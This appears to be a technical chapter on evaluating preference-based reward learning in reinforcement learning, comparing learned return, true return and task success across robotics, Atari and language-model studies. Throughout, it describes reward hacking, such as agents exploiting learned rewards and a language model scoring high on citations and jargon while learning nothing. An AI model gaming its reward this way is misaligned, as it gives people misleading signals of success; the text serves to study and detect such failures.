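One check separates the second cause from the other three. Ng (2018) calls it the Optimization Verification test in *Machine Learning Yearning* and gives the example of a program that learns to land a helicopter with the engine off, but lands it worse than a human pilot does. The test compares the rewards of the two landings, and it works with any pilot who lands better than the program. If the pilot's landing gets the higher reward, the reward function ranks the two correctly and the learning algorithm failed to find the better one. If the pilot's landing gets the same reward or less, the reward function is at fault.

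For a learned reward, the reference policy can take the pilot's place. Suppose that on Walker the preference-trained policy has a true return of 450 and the reference policy 900. A frozen copy of the reward model then scores episodes from both. Here are two possible outcomes:

| Policy | True return | Learned return, case A | Learned return, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference-trained | 450 | 310 | 700 |
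| Reference | 900 | 520 | 520 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable, because the scale of the learned reward is arbitrary.

In case A, the reference policy scores higher than the trained policy on both rewards. The reward model ranks the two policies correctly, but the training algorithm reached a learned return of only 310, although the reference policy shows that 520 is possible. Policy optimisation failed, so longer training or more exploration would help more than collecting more comparisons. In case B, the reference policy has a higher true return but a lower learned return. The algorithm found behaviour that the reward model scores 180 points above good walking. The error is in the reward model, and a stronger algorithm might well make the walking worse.

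Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, filled in this table for three simulated robot tasks. They fitted each reward model to 52,326 comparisons, and it ranked at least 92 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. Each cell gives the preference-trained policy first and the reference policy second:

| Task | Learned return | True return |
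|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 |
| Feeding a patient | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 |
| Scratching an itch | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 |

All three tasks look like case B. The reaching arm folded up and spun very fast. The feeding robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head, because in nearly all the training episodes the spoon approached the mouth from the front. In those episodes, a smaller signed distance between spoon and mouth always meant progress, so they gave the reward model no evidence that the distance should stop at zero. Tien and colleagues conclude that the poor results did not come from a failure of reinforcement learning.

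A success rate can replace true return in the table. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of three. They trained some policies on Robometer, a frozen reward model that scores camera images, and others on the simulator's task-completion signal. Training on Robometer raised the Robometer score by 0.137 and the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, while training on the completion signal raised them by 0.062 and 13.9 points. The 3.7-point difference in success is no larger than its margin of error. The errors are clearer evidence against Robometer. Training on it raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points, compared with 1.6 points for training on the completion signal. Robometer scored these mistakes far above most other failures because opening any drawer looks like progress.

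Learned returns need error bars as much as true returns do. From a second starting policy, the completion-trained policies had a success rate 4.9 points higher, with a margin of error of 3.0. But the Robometer scores differed by 0.006, with a margin of error of 0.022, so based on this table alone, the result could be case A or case B.

### What the table leaves open

In case A, the reward model ranks these two policies correctly, but it may still misjudge others. A third policy might have a learned return of 800 and spend the episode lying on its back. Better optimisation could then find that policy and turn case A into case B.

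An optimisation failure can come from the learned reward rather than the algorithm. Even a learned reward whose best policy is the right one can be hard to learn from, for instance because it is noisy from step to step or gives no credit for early progress. If the reward model kept changing during training, the policy also spent most of its time maximising earlier versions of it. Training a new policy on the frozen model would help show whether those changes caused the failure.

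In case B, the same four numbers can come from a reward model that fits badly, one that fits mistaken answers, or one that correctly learned an unusual wish of the raters. If the model learned an unusual wish, it is debatable whether anything went wrong, since the policy may be doing exactly what the raters asked for. The table also doesn't show where the reward model is wrong. The reference policy may walk in a way that appeared in none of the clips, so its learned return may be low simply because the reward model is extrapolating.

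### Where the Atari reward models disagreed with the game

To examine case B, Ibarz and colleagues plotted learned reward against true reward. They froze a trained policy and its reward model, recorded the policy's play, and cut it into stretches of 25 steps (about 1.7 seconds) and of 1,000 steps. Each dot in the plot is one stretch. If the two rewards differ only by a scale factor and a constant, all the dots lie on a straight line.

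With simulated answers, the dots were reasonably close to a line in most games, especially over 1,000 steps, so Ibarz and colleagues ruled out a badly fitting reward model as the main cause in those games. The fitting loss alone would have been a worse guide. On Enduro it was more than four times its lowest possible value, because points accumulate with speed and the simulated teacher preferred one clip even when the two were nearly identical. The reward model missed many of these tiny differences but learned that crashes are bad, and the policy played well.

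Reward models trained on human answers showed other patterns. On Q\*bert, a game about colouring tiles, the learned return over 25 steps did not distinguish covering one tile from covering two. This hardly mattered over 1,000 steps, where the points on the scatter plot lined up. Hero was similar. A scatter plot of short stretches alone would have made both models look worse than they were.

On Montezuma's Revenge, the reward model trained on simulated answers tracked the score, but the one trained on human answers didn't. Raters marked down clips in which the character died, although the game takes no points away for dying, so the policy learned to be passive. On Pong and Breakout, raters cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the policy could sometimes gain learned reward by missing the ball and getting an easy hit after the restart. These are examples of the fourth cause,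 and careful raters with the same priorities would have produced the same results.

Mistaken answers, the third cause, can look the same in a scatter plot, so Ibarz and colleagues gave the simulated teacher a fixed error rate. The teacher's aims stay correct, so any loss of score comes from its mistakes. Montezuma's Revenge is very sensitive to errors at human rates, so they attribute its poor result partly to mistakes and partly to the raters' dislike of dying. How much each contributed is uncertain, because these plots include only one human-trained run per game.

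### When a new policy trains on a frozen reward model

The scatter plots only cover play from a policy that trained alongside the reward model. A different policy may visit situations where the two rewards no longer agree, and the plots would not show this. Ibarz and colleagues tested for it by freezing the reward model from their best run of each game and training a new agent on it from scratch.

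Ibarz and colleagues trained a new agent in each of nine games on a reward model that was complete before training began. The new agent did not do significantly better than the original in any game, although a complete reward model might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In their plots of one run from each of these three games, the learned return rises during training while the game score collapses. The game score alone would have looked like an ordinary failure to learn, but the learned return shows that the agent was successfully learning to maximize a reward it could exploit.

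*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) offers an explanation for failures like these: the reward model treats the expectation of reward as reward. People like a clip that ends in a promising position, and a reward model given only the clip may assign points to the position itself.

A small example based on theirs shows how much damage this can do. Suppose that reaching a goal earns 20, each step at the waypoint just before it earns −1, and returning to the waypoint takes 100 steps with no reward. Each circuit earns 19 in 102 steps, or 0.19 per step. Now suppose the reward model gives the waypoint +1 instead of −1. The circuit then earns a learned reward of 21 / 102 = 0.21 per step, but waiting at the waypoint earns 1 per step. A policy that maximises learned reward waits there forever and collects a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible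 result. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it rewards changes of position, so an agent that stays put gains nothing.

This explanation probably doesn't cover everything that happened in Atari. Most runs used a simulated teacher, which adds up points without any expectations about the future. The automatic pairs could have had the same effect, since they favour the expert's clips whether or not the expert scores in them. Ibarz and colleagues point to timing. A comparison of 25-step clips doesn't show which step earned the points, so the reward model may give reward slightly too early, and an agent can exploit that by repeatedly getting close to the reward.

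A related failure appeared in Pong when Christiano and colleagues gathered all the comparisons at the beginning of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long, repetitive volleys. Untrained agents lose most points, so the early clips probably contained many misses and few winning shots. The true return of endless volleys is about zero, the same as for an agent that wins half its points. If the reward model doesn't give a winning policy a higher return than the volleys, it never learned to reward winning points.

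Both groups found that collecting comparisons throughout training largely prevents such exploits, because the new behaviour soon appears in the clips and raters can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent reward hacking only with frozen reward models. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) includes a baseline in which the reward model stops learning early while the policy continues. True performance collapsed in an environment called Absent Supervisor, but a frozen model was good enough where the early data already captured the true reward.

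### Reading learned return during training

If the reward model changes during training, the usual curve of learned return reflects changes in both the policy and the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues normalized the learned reward every 100,000 steps to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05 over all the clips compared so far. This keeps training stable but makes the curve almost impossible to interpret.

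Even a perfect reward model can produce a falling curve this way. Suppose Walker earns a true reward of 0.3 per step at an early checkpoint, when the clips average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Walker is one standard deviation above the mean, so its rescaled reward is 0.05 per step and its learned return is 50. Later it earns 0.6 per step, but by then the clips average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. It is now half a standard deviation above the mean, so its learned return falls to 25 even though its true return has doubled from 300 to 600.

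The remedy is to save the policy at regular intervals and score every saved version with the same reward model. On the later scale, the early checkpoint gets (0.3 − 0.5) / 0.2 × 0.05 = −0.05 per step, a learned return of −50, so the curve now rises from −50 to 25. Some algorithms do something similar during training. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) recalculates the reward of all stored experience whenever the reward model changes, so that the policy never learns from a mixture of scales.

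The final reward model, the natural choice for rescoring, can hide earlier exploits. If the policy discovered an exploit halfway through training and raters corrected it later, the final model gives the halfway checkpoint a low score, even though the model in use at the time gave it a high one. Ibarz and colleagues saw temporary drops in game score together with rises in learned reward, especially with noisy answers. To find such episodes, one can score neighbouring checkpoints with the model that was in use between them and compare the result with true return.

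A frozen reward model requires no rescoring, and several papers from 2026 plot both curves for language models. Most use a second scoring system, often called gold, in place of a true reward. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains policies on different reward models and rates each policy's progress by its own reward model and by a common gold standard. Between steps 320 and 460, one policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502. The paper warns against comparing the values of ratings from different reward models, because they come from separate fits.

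The training and true reward curves can separate even if the true reward doesn't fall. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a legal reasoning model on a reward for surface features such as citations and legal jargon. That reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 over about 15,000 reward calls, while the true reward stayed near zero. The run looked successful by the training reward, but the model learned nothing about the law. The paper also reports a gap of about 1.1 between the gains in the two rewards, but this figure depends on the scale of the training reward.

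*Rubric Dropout* (2026) shows a more familiar curve, from a language model trained to meet checklists for medical answers. The training measure and the gold score rose together until step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent. The gold score then declined while the training measure kept rising to 72 per cent. Stopping at step 240 would have produced the best policy of the run, but nothing in the training measure's curve marks that step.

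### What counts as reward hacking?

The learned and true returns can differ without reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a learned reward off by a constant gives the policy nothing to exploit. The paper also notes that true reward can follow several paths during optimisation, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

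Researchers define reward hacking differently, so some results count as reward hacking under one definition but not another. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the first formal definition, which applies to pairs of rewards instead of particular policies. A learned reward is unhackable if a policy change that raises its expected return can never lower the expected true return. When all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random, this condition holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Nearly every learned reward is therefore hackable, so the definition doesn't help much with judging a particular training run.

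*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that an experimenter can check. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving or the policy before training, and requires the learned reward to correlate with the true reward on the situations and actions that occur under that policy. Optimising the learned reward is then reward hacking if

J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

where J(π, R) is the expected true return of the trained policy π. In words, training on a seemingly reasonable reward left the policy worse than it was to begin with. The definition is in current use, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build a training method on it that prepares for the worst true reward with a given correlation.

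A third approach uses the best policy as the baseline instead of the starting one. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, call a reward misspecified if its best policy has a lower true return than the best policy for the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses the slope of a curve, treating overoptimization as the stage at which more learned reward strictly lowers true reward.

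In Case B on Walker, the preference-trained policy has a true return of 450, and the reward model scores it above a reference policy with 900. If the policy started at 300, it improved, so this would not be reward hacking under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*. If it started at 500, it would be. If true return had risen from 300 to 600 and then fallen to 450 while learned return kept rising, the last part of the run would be overoptimization, even though the policy ended up better than it began. The drawer-opening robots in *CriticHack* fall outside the base-policy definition when success is the true reward, because they succeeded more often after training. But they also opened the wrong drawer more often, which most people would want to know.

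Outside reward learning, the term is broader still. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it for any effective but unintended way of obtaining reward, including exploiting bugs in a simulator whose reward function is reasonable. A walking robot that gains speed from a physics error would raise its true and learned returns together, so the exploit would not show up in the two-by-two table or the curves. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) separates reward hacking, which happens during training, from specification gaming, in which a finished model exploits flaws in the task its user sets. The learned return from training can't reveal specification gaming either, because the reward model never scored the flawed task.

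## What does task success add, and how are the three numbers read together?

The true reward in an experiment is usually code that an engineer wrote, and it often measures progress towards the goal instead of whether the goal was reached. Rewarding a robot arm only when its hand reaches the target would be accurate, but an untrained arm almost never gets there, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Engineers therefore also reward getting close, gripping or lifting. Lee and colleagues chose tasks with these *dense* rewards for their benchmark because rewards given only at the goal add a separate exploration problem. A dense true reward is itself a proxy, and a policy can exploit it just as it can exploit a learned reward.

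Suppose a robot arm earns 0.8 per step while its hand is near the target, plus a bonus of 50 for finishing, which ends the episode. An arm that hovers near the target for 500 steps earns 0.8 × 500 = 400. An arm that finishes at step 100 earns 0.8 × 100 + 50 = 130. The arm that fails earns about three times as much. The bonus would have to exceed 320 to reverse the order. Alternatively, the episode could continue after the arm finishes and, instead of the bonus, pay 1 for each of the remaining 400 steps, which would give the successful arm 480.

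### How manipulation benchmarks define success

Meta-World, a collection of 50 simulated tasks for one robot arm, uses the second repair. Its reward lies between 0 and 10 per step, with 10 for a solved task, and an episode lasts 500 steps. *Meta-World* (2019), the paper that introduced it, still doesn't score policies by return, because the reward doesn't directly indicate how successful a policy is. It uses a yes-or-no test for each task, typically

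success if ‖o − g‖ < ε

where o is the position of the object, g is the goal and ε is a small distance. The hand must come within 5 cm of the target in the reaching task, and a handle must come within 2 cm of its pressed position. The hammering task instead requires the nail to move more than 9 cm into the block.

The reaching task shows why the success test is needed. Its reward is 10 within 5 cm of the target and 10 / (1 + 9d²) outside, where d is the distance beyond 5 cm divided by the hand's starting distance from the target. If the hand starts 30 cm away and hovers at 6 cm, it earns 9.9 per step, 1 per cent less than a hand that has arrived. With a steady approach, a hand that gets to 6 cm in 50 steps and hovers there earns about 4,700 per episode without succeeding, which is more than the 4,500 or so earned by a hand that succeeds by arriving in 100 steps and staying.

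The two measures can also disagree in the other direction. In the pick-and-place task, a puck within 7 cm of its target counts as a success, but the full reward requires it to be within 5 cm. A robot that holds the puck 6 cm away succeeds but earns a reward of at most 7 per step.

Lee and colleagues use these tests for their two arm tasks, pressing a button and sweeping a puck into a hole. They do not use them for walking, because it has no finished state to test for and its reward comes close to describing the goal. Verma and Metcalf divide their tasks the same way. For one arm task, opening a window, they also plot both measures, and their method beats its main competitor at every error rate they gave the simulated teacher.

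When a simulated teacher ranks clips by the dense reward, a learner could reproduce that reward perfectly but hover at 6 cm and get a success rate of zero. The reference policy trains on the same reward and may hover too, so the learner's success rate should be compared with the reference's as well as with 100 per cent.

### Success at any time or at the end

Researchers also disagree about when to apply the test. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) follows the original Meta-World rule, which requires only one moment within the threshold. *Chunking the Critic* (2025) uses the same tasks but counts only the final time step, to better match real use. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots on a learned reward, counts success at any time, even if the robot lifts an object only briefly. *LIBERO-Industry* (2026), a benchmark of factory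 tasks, applies its test at a point fixed in advance.

Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, measured how much the rule matters. They recorded thousands of episodes in which a three-fingered robot pushed a cube to a target or lifted it into a given pose:

| Recordings | Success at the end | Success at any time |
|---|---|---|
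| Push, simulated: half expert, half weak policy | 53% | 86% |
| Push, simulated: policies from all stages of training | 76% | 77% |
| Lift, simulated: half expert, half weak policy | 50% | 93% |
| Lift, simulated: policies from all stages of training | 68% | 84% |
| Lift, real robot: expert | 67% | 87% |

For both simulated tasks, which set of recordings looks better depends on whether success means reaching the target at any point in the episode or being there at the end. The weak policy causes this reversal. The expert half of the first set succeeds 94 per cent of the time under either rule, so the weak half must reach the target at some point in about 78 per cent of episodes but end there in 12 per cent. Gürtler and colleagues point out that a cube can easily pass through the target by accident, while keeping it there is much harder. They use success at the end as their main measure.

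Whether to count success at any point in an episode or only at the end depends on the task. A button needs to be pressed only once, but a cup placed on a shelf has to stay there. Computing both success rates from the same episodes takes almost no extra work, and a large gap between them means that the policy reaches the goal and then loses it.

Evaluators must also choose which version of the policy to test. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, describes choosing the saved version with the highest success rate as a common approach, and *Meta-World* reports maximum success rates. Luck inflates a maximum, so if a policy's real success rate stays at 50 per cent, the best of ten 20-episode tests will still average about 67 per cent. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* avoids this bias by averaging over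 the last few tests.

### When return and success rank policies differently

The pushing reward of Gürtler and colleagues falls smoothly with distance. When the cube is 3 cm from the target, the reward is 0.82 per step, close to the invented 0.8, but success requires the cube to be within 2 cm. An episode in which the cube stayed 3 cm away for all 750 steps would have a return of about 617 and fail. The expert's recordings on the real robot have an average return of 660 and a success rate of 92 per cent.

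Their experiments include such a reversal. Two offline algorithms, IQL and CRR, learned to lift the cube from real recordings of mixed quality. IQL had a return of 827 and CRR 633, but IQL succeeded in 11 per cent of episodes and CRR in 17 per cent. IQL often moved the cube close to the goal pose but not close enough. CRR was further away on average but got close enough more often. The difference in success is uncertain, because the standard deviations over five training runs were 13 and 9 percentage points. The difference in return is much clearer, so someone who saw only the returns would confidently choose IQL.

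### What happened when Meta-World's rewards changed

A success rate also depends on the reward that the policy trained on. After Meta-World's release, its developers replaced the original dense rewards with new ones under the same name. In the pick-and-place task, the maximum reward per step fell from about 1,200 to 10. Later papers unknowingly compared results from different versions.

McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-World+*, reran several algorithms on both versions. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for three methods that train one policy on ten tasks:

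| Method | Published | Rerun, old rewards | Rerun, new rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SM | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
| PaCo | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

When both methods train on the new rewards, SM is slightly ahead of MOORE. The published results put MOORE 17 points ahead, but SM's published figure matches the rerun on the old rewards, while MOORE's came from the new ones. McLean and colleagues suggest that the new rewards are easier to learn because all tasks give rewards on a similar scale, which helps the network that predicts future reward. The effect depends on the algorithm, since MAML, which learns to adapt quickly to new tasks, did about equally well with either version.

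The reward version matters for preference learning because normalised success depends on which version the reference policy was trained on. A preference-trained policy that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would have a normalised success of 2.3 against a PaCo reference trained on the old rewards and 0.8 against one trained on the new rewards. The version also changes how often a noisy simulated teacher errs. Two 50-step clips whose returns differ by 1 per cent of the maximum are 600 points apart on the old scale, and the teacher almost never errs. On the new scale they are 5 points apart, and it errs about once in 150 answers.

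*Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) had already traced a difference between its baseline results and the original ones to the rewritten rewards. *Meta-World+* keeps both versions of the rewards and lets users select one, so researchers can now report which version they used.

### What a success rate hides

Task success counts a failed episode as zero, however it failed. *ManipScope* (2026), a benchmark for robots that follow instructions, separates choosing the wrong object from choosing the right one and dropping it. It records which object the robot touches first and, after a failure, which objects moved more than 5 cm. Neither record is perfect, since the first touch, for example, can be accidental. When learning from preferences, the distinction helps in deciding what data to collect next. Reaching for the wrong object suggests that the reward model needs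 comparisons between objects, while dropping the right one may be a control problem.

Partial scores show how far failed attempts got. *Robocasa-Mem* (2026) divides each household task into stages and averages their success rates. If a robot completes a task's three stages in 90, 60 and 10 per cent of episodes respectively, its stage completion rate is 53 per cent, although it may finish the whole task in only 10 per cent.

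*LIBERO-Industry* reports one rate for the pieces that a robot moves to their destination and another that also counts the pieces already there. Suppose the robot has to add three pieces to a tray that holds two. If it places all three but knocks out one of the old ones, the first rate is 3/3 and the second is 4/5. A reward model trained on clips that focus on the new pieces could easily fail to detect the damage.

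A robot can also succeed by luck. In one *Robocasa-Mem* task, the robot puts sugar in either of two cups and must later select the same cup. A robot that remembers nothing and picks at random will be right half the time, so 50% is a better baseline here than zero. Repeating the task from many starting positions would expose most lucky completions.

Quality and safety need their own measurements. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated off-road vehicle to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They fitted a reward model to 350 human comparisons, and some versions also used the reasons people gave, such as "safe clearance". They then trained the policy on the environment's reward plus the weighted learned reward.

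The study names four measures: combined reward, clearance, path length and success. Clearance is the smallest distance to an obstacle during a run. Success means reaching the goal in time without a collision, so a near miss counts the same as a run with plenty of room. Three people also compared runs without knowing which policy had produced them. With a weight of 0.2 on the learned reward, the results were:

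| What the reward model learned from | Clearance | Path length | Success | Blind preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 1.78 | 11.72 | 65.0% | 23.1% |
| Comparisons and reasons | 2.01 | 11.65 | 68.3% | 66.6% |
| Comparisons, with a smoothness penalty | 2.05 | 12.04 | 81.7% | 81.8% |
| Comparisons and reasons, with the penalty | 2.18 | 11.20 | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The third policy succeeds most often but takes the longest paths. The fourth keeps the greatest distance from obstacles and takes the shortest paths. The judges liked both about equally. The order could easily change in a repetition, because the standard deviation is 7.1 points for the third policy's success rate and more than 1 for both path lengths. Given these numbers, the choice between them depends on how much worse a collision is than a detour.

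Combined reward can't settle the choice, because it includes the learned reward. Scoring policies by this sum favors a policy trained on it over one trained only on the environment's reward. Each row of the table also uses a different reward model, so the four sums have different units.

### Averages taken over successes only

A robot that crashes after two metres has a short path, so including failed runs can improve a policy's average path length when it crashes. Many researchers would therefore average over successful runs only, but this can make a policy that fails the hard cases look better than it is.

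Suppose two policies drive through 100 scenes, of which 60 are easy and 40 are hard:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy scenes solved, average path | 60 of 60, 10.0 m | 60 of 60, 9.5 m |
| Hard scenes solved, average path | 0 of 40 | 30 of 40, 20.0 m |
| Success rate | 60% | 90% |
| Average path over successes | 10.0 m | 13.0 m |

Policy B takes shorter paths than policy A on the easy scenes and solves most of the hard ones, yet its average path is 3 m longer. The hard scenes require long paths, and A fails them, so they don't count toward its average. Completion time, energy use and clearance have the same problem whenever harder scenes affect them.

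One remedy is to compare path lengths only on scenes that both policies solve, and to report the success rates alongside. The lengths are then 10.0 m for A and 9.5 m for B. This comparison is fair, but it ignores the hard scenes.

Another option is to count each failure as the maximum. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) does this for time, treating every failed run as if it had used all available steps. On a simulated lifting task, its method for retrying after mistakes reduced the average from 205 steps to 162. If each failure counts as 40 m, A averages 22.0 m and B 15.7 m. The value assigned to failures is arbitrary, though, and the average doesn't show whether a policy improved by failing less or by moving more efficiently.

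*Robotic Manipulation via Imitation Learning* (2025) lists success weighted by path length among its measures. This measure gives each failure zero and each success the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. If the shortest paths are 9 m in easy scenes and 18 m in hard ones, A scores 0.54 and B scores 0.84. The measure needs no arbitrary penalty, but it requires knowing the shortest path, and it rewards passing close to obstacles.

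Nayak and colleagues found that adding the learned reward shortened the average path from 11.02 to 10.92 and raised success from 67.5 to 77.5 per cent. They don't specify whether the path lengths include failed runs. The difference in average length is tiny compared with the spread of lengths, so the higher success rate is the stronger evidence of improvement.

### Patterns across the three measures

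In the table below, "high" means about equal to the reference policy's value or above it, and "low" means clearly below it. The same frozen reward model has to compute learned return for both policies, as in the two-by-two comparison. The reference policy should do well on the task, since matching a reference that fails means little.

| Learned return | True return | Success | Likeliest explanation | Rival explanation | Next test |
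|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The reward model and the training both worked | The task needs little reward information, or both policies exploit the simulator | Train on zero or random reward, and watch some episodes |
| High | High | Low | The true reward pays for nearly finishing, and the policy hovers | The policy finishes but then loses the goal | Plot the distance to the goal over time |
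| High | Low | High | The policy finishes, but the true reward pays more for something else, such as a longer episode | The success test counts accidental completions | Split the true return into its parts, and count success at the end |
| High | Low | Low | Reward hacking | The raters made mistakes or wanted something else | Ask careful raters to compare clips from both policies |
| Low | High | High | The reward model prefers the reference's style, which the task doesn't require | The reward model changed after the policy had learned from it | Score saved policies with the reward models of their time |
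| Low | High | Low | The true reward pays well for easy behaviour | Training stopped before the policy learned to finish | Compare with a random policy's return, then train longer |
| Low | Low | High | The policy finishes slowly or clumsily | The completions are lucky, or the test is too easy | Measure time and clearance from new starting positions |
| Low | Low | Low | The algorithm failed to maximise the learned reward | The learned reward is too noisy or gives credit too late | Train a second algorithm on the frozen reward model |

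Suppose a preference-trained arm has a learned return of 480, a true return of 4,700 and a success rate of 20 per cent, while the reference scores 450, 4,500 and 85 per cent, which is the pattern in the second row. If counting success at any time raises the arm's rate only to 22 per cent, the arm rarely reaches the goal, so hovering is the better explanation. More answers from a simulated teacher that uses the same dense reward probably won't help in that case, because the reward model's preferences already match the teacher's. If the rate instead rises to 90 per cent, the arm reaches the goal and then drifts away.

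Averages can hide differences between successful and failed episodes, so it helps to calculate them separately for each group. If an arm's successful episodes have an average true return of 130 and its failed ones 400, the true reward is higher for failure than for success, even if the overall averages look reasonable. Splitting the learned return in the same way shows whether the reward model has the same fault. This also works on a physical robot with no written reward. If the robot's failed episodes receive more learned reward than its successful ones, people can compare clips of both. If they prefer the successes, the reward model is wrong. If they prefer the failures, they may be judging something that the success test leaves out, or the clips may be too short to show the outcome. Some studies also use a model to judge success from video, which adds that model's errors to the comparison.

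## Is the learned reward responsible for the score?

A preference-trained policy can match its reference policy on every measure even if its reward model contains no useful information. For example, a policy that learns from recordings may score well by imitating them. Researchers check for this with the trivial-reward control, in which they train the policy again with a constant such as zero in place of the learned reward. When a policy and its reward model train together, new comparisons keep correcting the reward model, and the final version may be no good for training any other policy. The retraining test checks for this by freezing the reward model and training a new policy on it from scratch.

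### Training on zeros

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, ran the trivial-reward control on 17 sets of recordings from D4RL. They trained policies on each set with the true reward, with a reward of zero at every step, and with the average reward of the whole set at every step. The returns below are averages of three runs with an algorithm called Advantage-Weighted Regression (AWR):

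| Recordings | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward | True reward | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 3898.3 | 3984.4 | 4096.0 | 2.5% |
| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 | 467.8 | 0.0% |
| HalfCheetah-random | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 | 11.0 | 20.0% |
| Hopper-medium | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1192.8 | 1152.1 | 0.0% |
| Maze2D-medium | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 134.6 | 86.3% |
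| Maze2D-umaze | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 104.4 | 87.3% |

HalfCheetah is a running robot, and Hopper is a one-legged robot. The word after the robot's name describes the policy that made the recordings, and "medium" means the policy was half-trained. In Maze2D, a ball has to reach a fixed target, but the recordings show it travelling to randomly chosen places.

The last column measures how much of the return depends on having the right reward:

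degradation = max(true − best trivial, 0) / (true − worst trivial) × 100%

"Best trivial" and "worst trivial" are the highest and lowest of the returns for the average reward, the zero reward and the random policy. The ratio is (4096.0 − 3984.4) / (4096.0 + 285.8), or 2.5 per cent, for HalfCheetah-medium and (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5), or about 87 per cent, for Maze2D-umaze. A policy can learn to run from the HalfCheetah recordings without any reward, because they show running. The maze recordings show journeys to many places, and only the reward identifies the target.

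Shin and colleagues then trained policies on rewards learned from a simulated teacher. They rescaled the returns so that the true reward scores 100 and a random policy scores 0. With their best method of choosing queries, the learned reward scored 93.5 on Maze2D-umaze after at most 15 comparisons, while the better of the two trivial rewards scored 12.8. On HalfCheetah-medium, the corresponding scores were 103.0 and 97.5. The Maze2D-umaze result is therefore much better evidence of reward learning than the HalfCheetah-medium result.

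One way to include the control in the score is to measure from the trivial-reward policy instead of the random one:

(learned − trivial) / (true − trivial) = (93.5 − 12.8) / (100 − 12.8) = 0.93

On HalfCheetah-medium, the same calculation gives 5.5 / 2.5 = 2.2. This ratio means very little because the true reward barely improves on the trivial one, so a small random difference would change the ratio a lot.

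Shin and colleagues kept five sets of recordings for testing reward learning, using a threshold of 20 per cent degradation, which HalfCheetah-random only just met. The choice of a kitchen task is harder to justify, because the kitchen scores are tiny and the table rounds them to one decimal place. On another set of kitchen recordings, the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3. The formula gives a degradation of zero for these scores, but the printed figure is 16.7 per cent.

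### A learned reward that scored 176

On HalfCheetah-expert, a learned reward scored 176.4, compared with 100 for the true reward. But the zero and average rewards, used as controls, also beat the true reward on these recordings, scoring 103 and 106. A score above 100 therefore doesn't by itself show that preferences taught the robot more than the true reward could.

The problem is the poor reference policy. Its return of 467.8 from expert recordings is about a ninth of what AWR achieved on HalfCheetah-medium, which contains recordings of a half-trained robot. A score of 176.4 corresponds to a return of −285.8 + 1.764 × 753.6 = 1,044, a quarter of that AWR result.

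The score is also a noisy average of three runs. Their interquartile mean, which gives the best and worst runs a quarter of the middle run's weight, is only 127.3. When Shin and colleagues chose the queries at random, the learned reward scored 104.3, about the same as a constant reward. The learned reward may have helped AWR on this task, but these results are weak evidence that it did.

### How a constant reward can leak information

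AWR compares the return R that followed each recorded action a with V(s), the average return from the same state s. It then trains the policy π to maximise the average of

log π(a|s) × exp[(R − V(s)) / β]

over the recordings, where β is a positive constant. The policy imitates all the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out better than usual. If every reward is zero, then R and V(s) are zero too, and every action gets a weight of exp(0) = 1. AWR then becomes *behavioural cloning*, which copies the recordings without judging them. Shin and colleagues think this explains the results on expert recordings, since many offline algorithms resemble behavioural cloning.

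A constant other than zero has the same effect if all the recordings are equally long. If some end early, their returns also depend on their length. Suppose two recordings pass through the same state, and one continues for 30 steps and the other for 10. With a reward of +1 per step, the returns are 30 and 10, and their average is 20. If β is 10, the weights are exp(1) = 2.7 and exp(−1) = 0.37, so the policy imitates the longer recording about seven times as strongly. A reward of −1 per step would reverse the weights.

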